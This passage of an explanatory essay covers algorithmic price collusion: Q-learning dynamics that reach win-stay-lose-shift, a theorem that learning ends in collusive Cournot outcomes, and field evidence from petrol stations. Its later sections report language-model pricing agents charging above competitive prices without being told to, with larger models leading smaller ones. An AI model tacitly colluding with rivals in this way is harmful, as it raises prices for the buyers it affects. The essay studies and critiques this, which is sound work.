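In a pricing or output game, a firm can cooperate a little at almost no cost near the competitive equilibrium. If both firms in the example produce 4 and one cuts its output by a small amount d, it loses d² and its rival gains 4d. A cut of 0.1 costs the firm 0.01 and earns the rival 0.4. The cut is worthwhile if the rival returns only about a fortieth of that benefit, whereas in the running Prisoner's Dilemma the other player must return more than half. Nobody has tested how much of the difference this explains.

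Q-learners can also change strategy abruptly, because a small change in their estimates can reverse which move they prefer, while policy-gradient learners shift gradually. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that these abrupt changes can take a pair from constant defection to cooperation if the initial estimates are high enough. Suppose a player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and 1.2 for defecting alone, the discount factor is 0.6, and both players use the same table of estimates.

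1. After mutual defection, the table values defecting at 0.8 and cooperating at 0.5. Both players defect and get 0, so the estimate of 0.8 sinks.
2. Once it drops below 0.5, both players switch to cooperation in the same round, because they share the table. Each gets 1.
3. After mutual cooperation, the table values defecting at 2 and cooperating at 1.5. The players therefore defect again, and for a while they alternate between the two outcomes. This pulls the estimate of 2 down towards 0.94.
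4. When it passes 1.5, they start to cooperate after mutual cooperation as well, and they keep doing so.

The agents end up with win-stay-lose-shift, which responds to a lone defection with one round of mutual defection. In this example, a defector gains 0.2 and loses 1 in the next round. The gain and the later loss are both 1 in the running Prisoner's Dilemma and both 2 in the two-output game above, so the strategy is not stable in either of those games at any discount factor below 1.

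The proof also requires the shared table, but the pricing agents had separate ones. Optimism mattered for them too. When Calvano and colleagues set all the initial estimates high and switched off random exploration, the agents colluded almost perfectly.

The choice between Q-learning and policy gradients does not by itself determine whether agents collude. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) found that learners that stored their estimates in a table charged the most. PPO, a policy-gradient method, and DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, generally came closer to the competitive price. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that soft actor-critic, a policy-gradient method that can choose any price in a range, often learned to collude. In 36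 per cent of his tests, the learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable. In the rest, the gain from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a per cent.

### A learning rule that always ends in collusion

The pricing simulations show what particular learners tend to do. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) prove a stronger result for the hypothesis-testing process described earlier, in which satisfied players explore less. They extend it to repeated games where players remember a fixed number of past rounds.

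Their theorem covers repeated Cournot competition between two or more firms. It requires a competitive equilibrium in which any firm would strictly lose by changing its output alone, and another combination of outputs that gives every firm more profit. The firms observe each other's outputs with some noise. If the noise is small enough and the firms are patient enough and remember enough rounds, some learning settings make every stochastically stable outcome collusive. In these outcomes, the least profitable firm earns more on average than the least profitable firm does at the competitive equilibrium. If the firms are identical and their joint profit is highest when all produce the same amount, their profits can get arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

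In the two-firm example, the proof's strategy is for each firm to produce 3 until someone visibly departs from the plan, and then for both to produce 4 for a set number of rounds. A firm that cheats gains at most 2.25 immediately and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to deter cheating if the firms are patient. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, but firms earn less there and therefore explore more. Over the long run, the process spends almost none of its time there, even though nobody has programmed the firms to maximise their joint profit.

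The theorem is of limited use for predicting how real markets behave. The firms need a model of the market to calculate their best replies, and they must hold their strategies fixed over the same periods and restart the game together. Wang and Wu acknowledge these requirements, and also that the number of histories grows quickly with memory. If each of two firms can produce any whole number of units from 0 to 12, remembering two rounds gives more than 28,000 possible histories. Like the earlier theorem, this one gives no bound on how long the firms would take to reach a collusive outcome.

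Learning time is also a problem for the simulations. If prices change hourly, a million periods take more than a century. Frick's learners needed about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing.

There is some field evidence that pricing software raises prices. As Frick recounts, Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had also adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station had. The increase took a couple of years. This fits collusion between algorithms, but firms rarely disclose what software they use, so we can't tell from the data how the increase came about.

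### Language models as sellers

Language models start with some knowledge of markets, so they don't need a million periods. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which the models charged more than the competitive price in repeated markets without being told to collude. The wording of the prompt changed the kind of reasoning the models wrote down.

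Models differ a great deal in the prices they set. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) had pairs of models set prices for 300 rounds under two prompts, one of which framed the task more competitively. On its index, values above 0 mean prices above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median of 1.14 under the ordinary prompt and 1.05 under the competitive one, while GPT-5 had medians of 0.54 and 0.36. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters priced below cost in most of its runs under the competitive prompt, with a median of −3.11. Each Claude and GPT-5 median comes from only three to five runs, and newer models have since replaced both.

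Mixing models may not protect buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two models of different sizes could collude more easily, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. When agents were told to avoid collusion but not how, they charged 28 to 30 per cent less than the competitive price in most reported conditions, and 2 per cent less when they had little data. But a seller that profits from high prices has no reason to add such an instruction.

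High prices don't always benefit the sellers, either. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in markets where buyers and sellers both make offers. Sellers that colluded more often earned less overall than those that colluded less. Oversight could curb collusion, but urgent pressure on the sellers could sustain it.

### Choosing whom to cooperate with

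The remedies for mutual defection encourage cooperation between two firms sharing a market just as they do between two farmers sharing a well. Opponent shaping would reward a firm for teaching its rival to keep prices high. Mixed-pool training could do more damage, because it teaches agents to work out how a stranger responds and to cooperate if that increases their own reward. The frozen pricing agents lacked this ability, so their high prices collapsed when they changed partners. This kind of failure in cross-play protects customers, though it would be a defect in a team of robots.

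The law gives buyers limited protection. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), coordination without communication is generally lawful in the United States, and the algorithmic pricing cases that had reached American courts involved some form of agreement. Showing that software punishes price cuts would not alone prove an agreement. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could at least test a firm's algorithm in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. The dispute over punishment suggests that such a test should measure prices as well as check for retaliation, and should run the algorithm against unfamiliar rivals and with learning switched on.

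A developer who controls all the agents could add the buyers' losses to the reward, but competing firms would have to give up profit to do so. Leaving outsiders out of the reward isn't always harmful. Fishers who agree to spare a declining stock may also help the people who will want to buy fish later. In the two-firm example, however, a seller that raises its output from 3 to 4 stops cooperating with its rival but helps its customers, so its designer has to decide which of them the agent should cooperate with.
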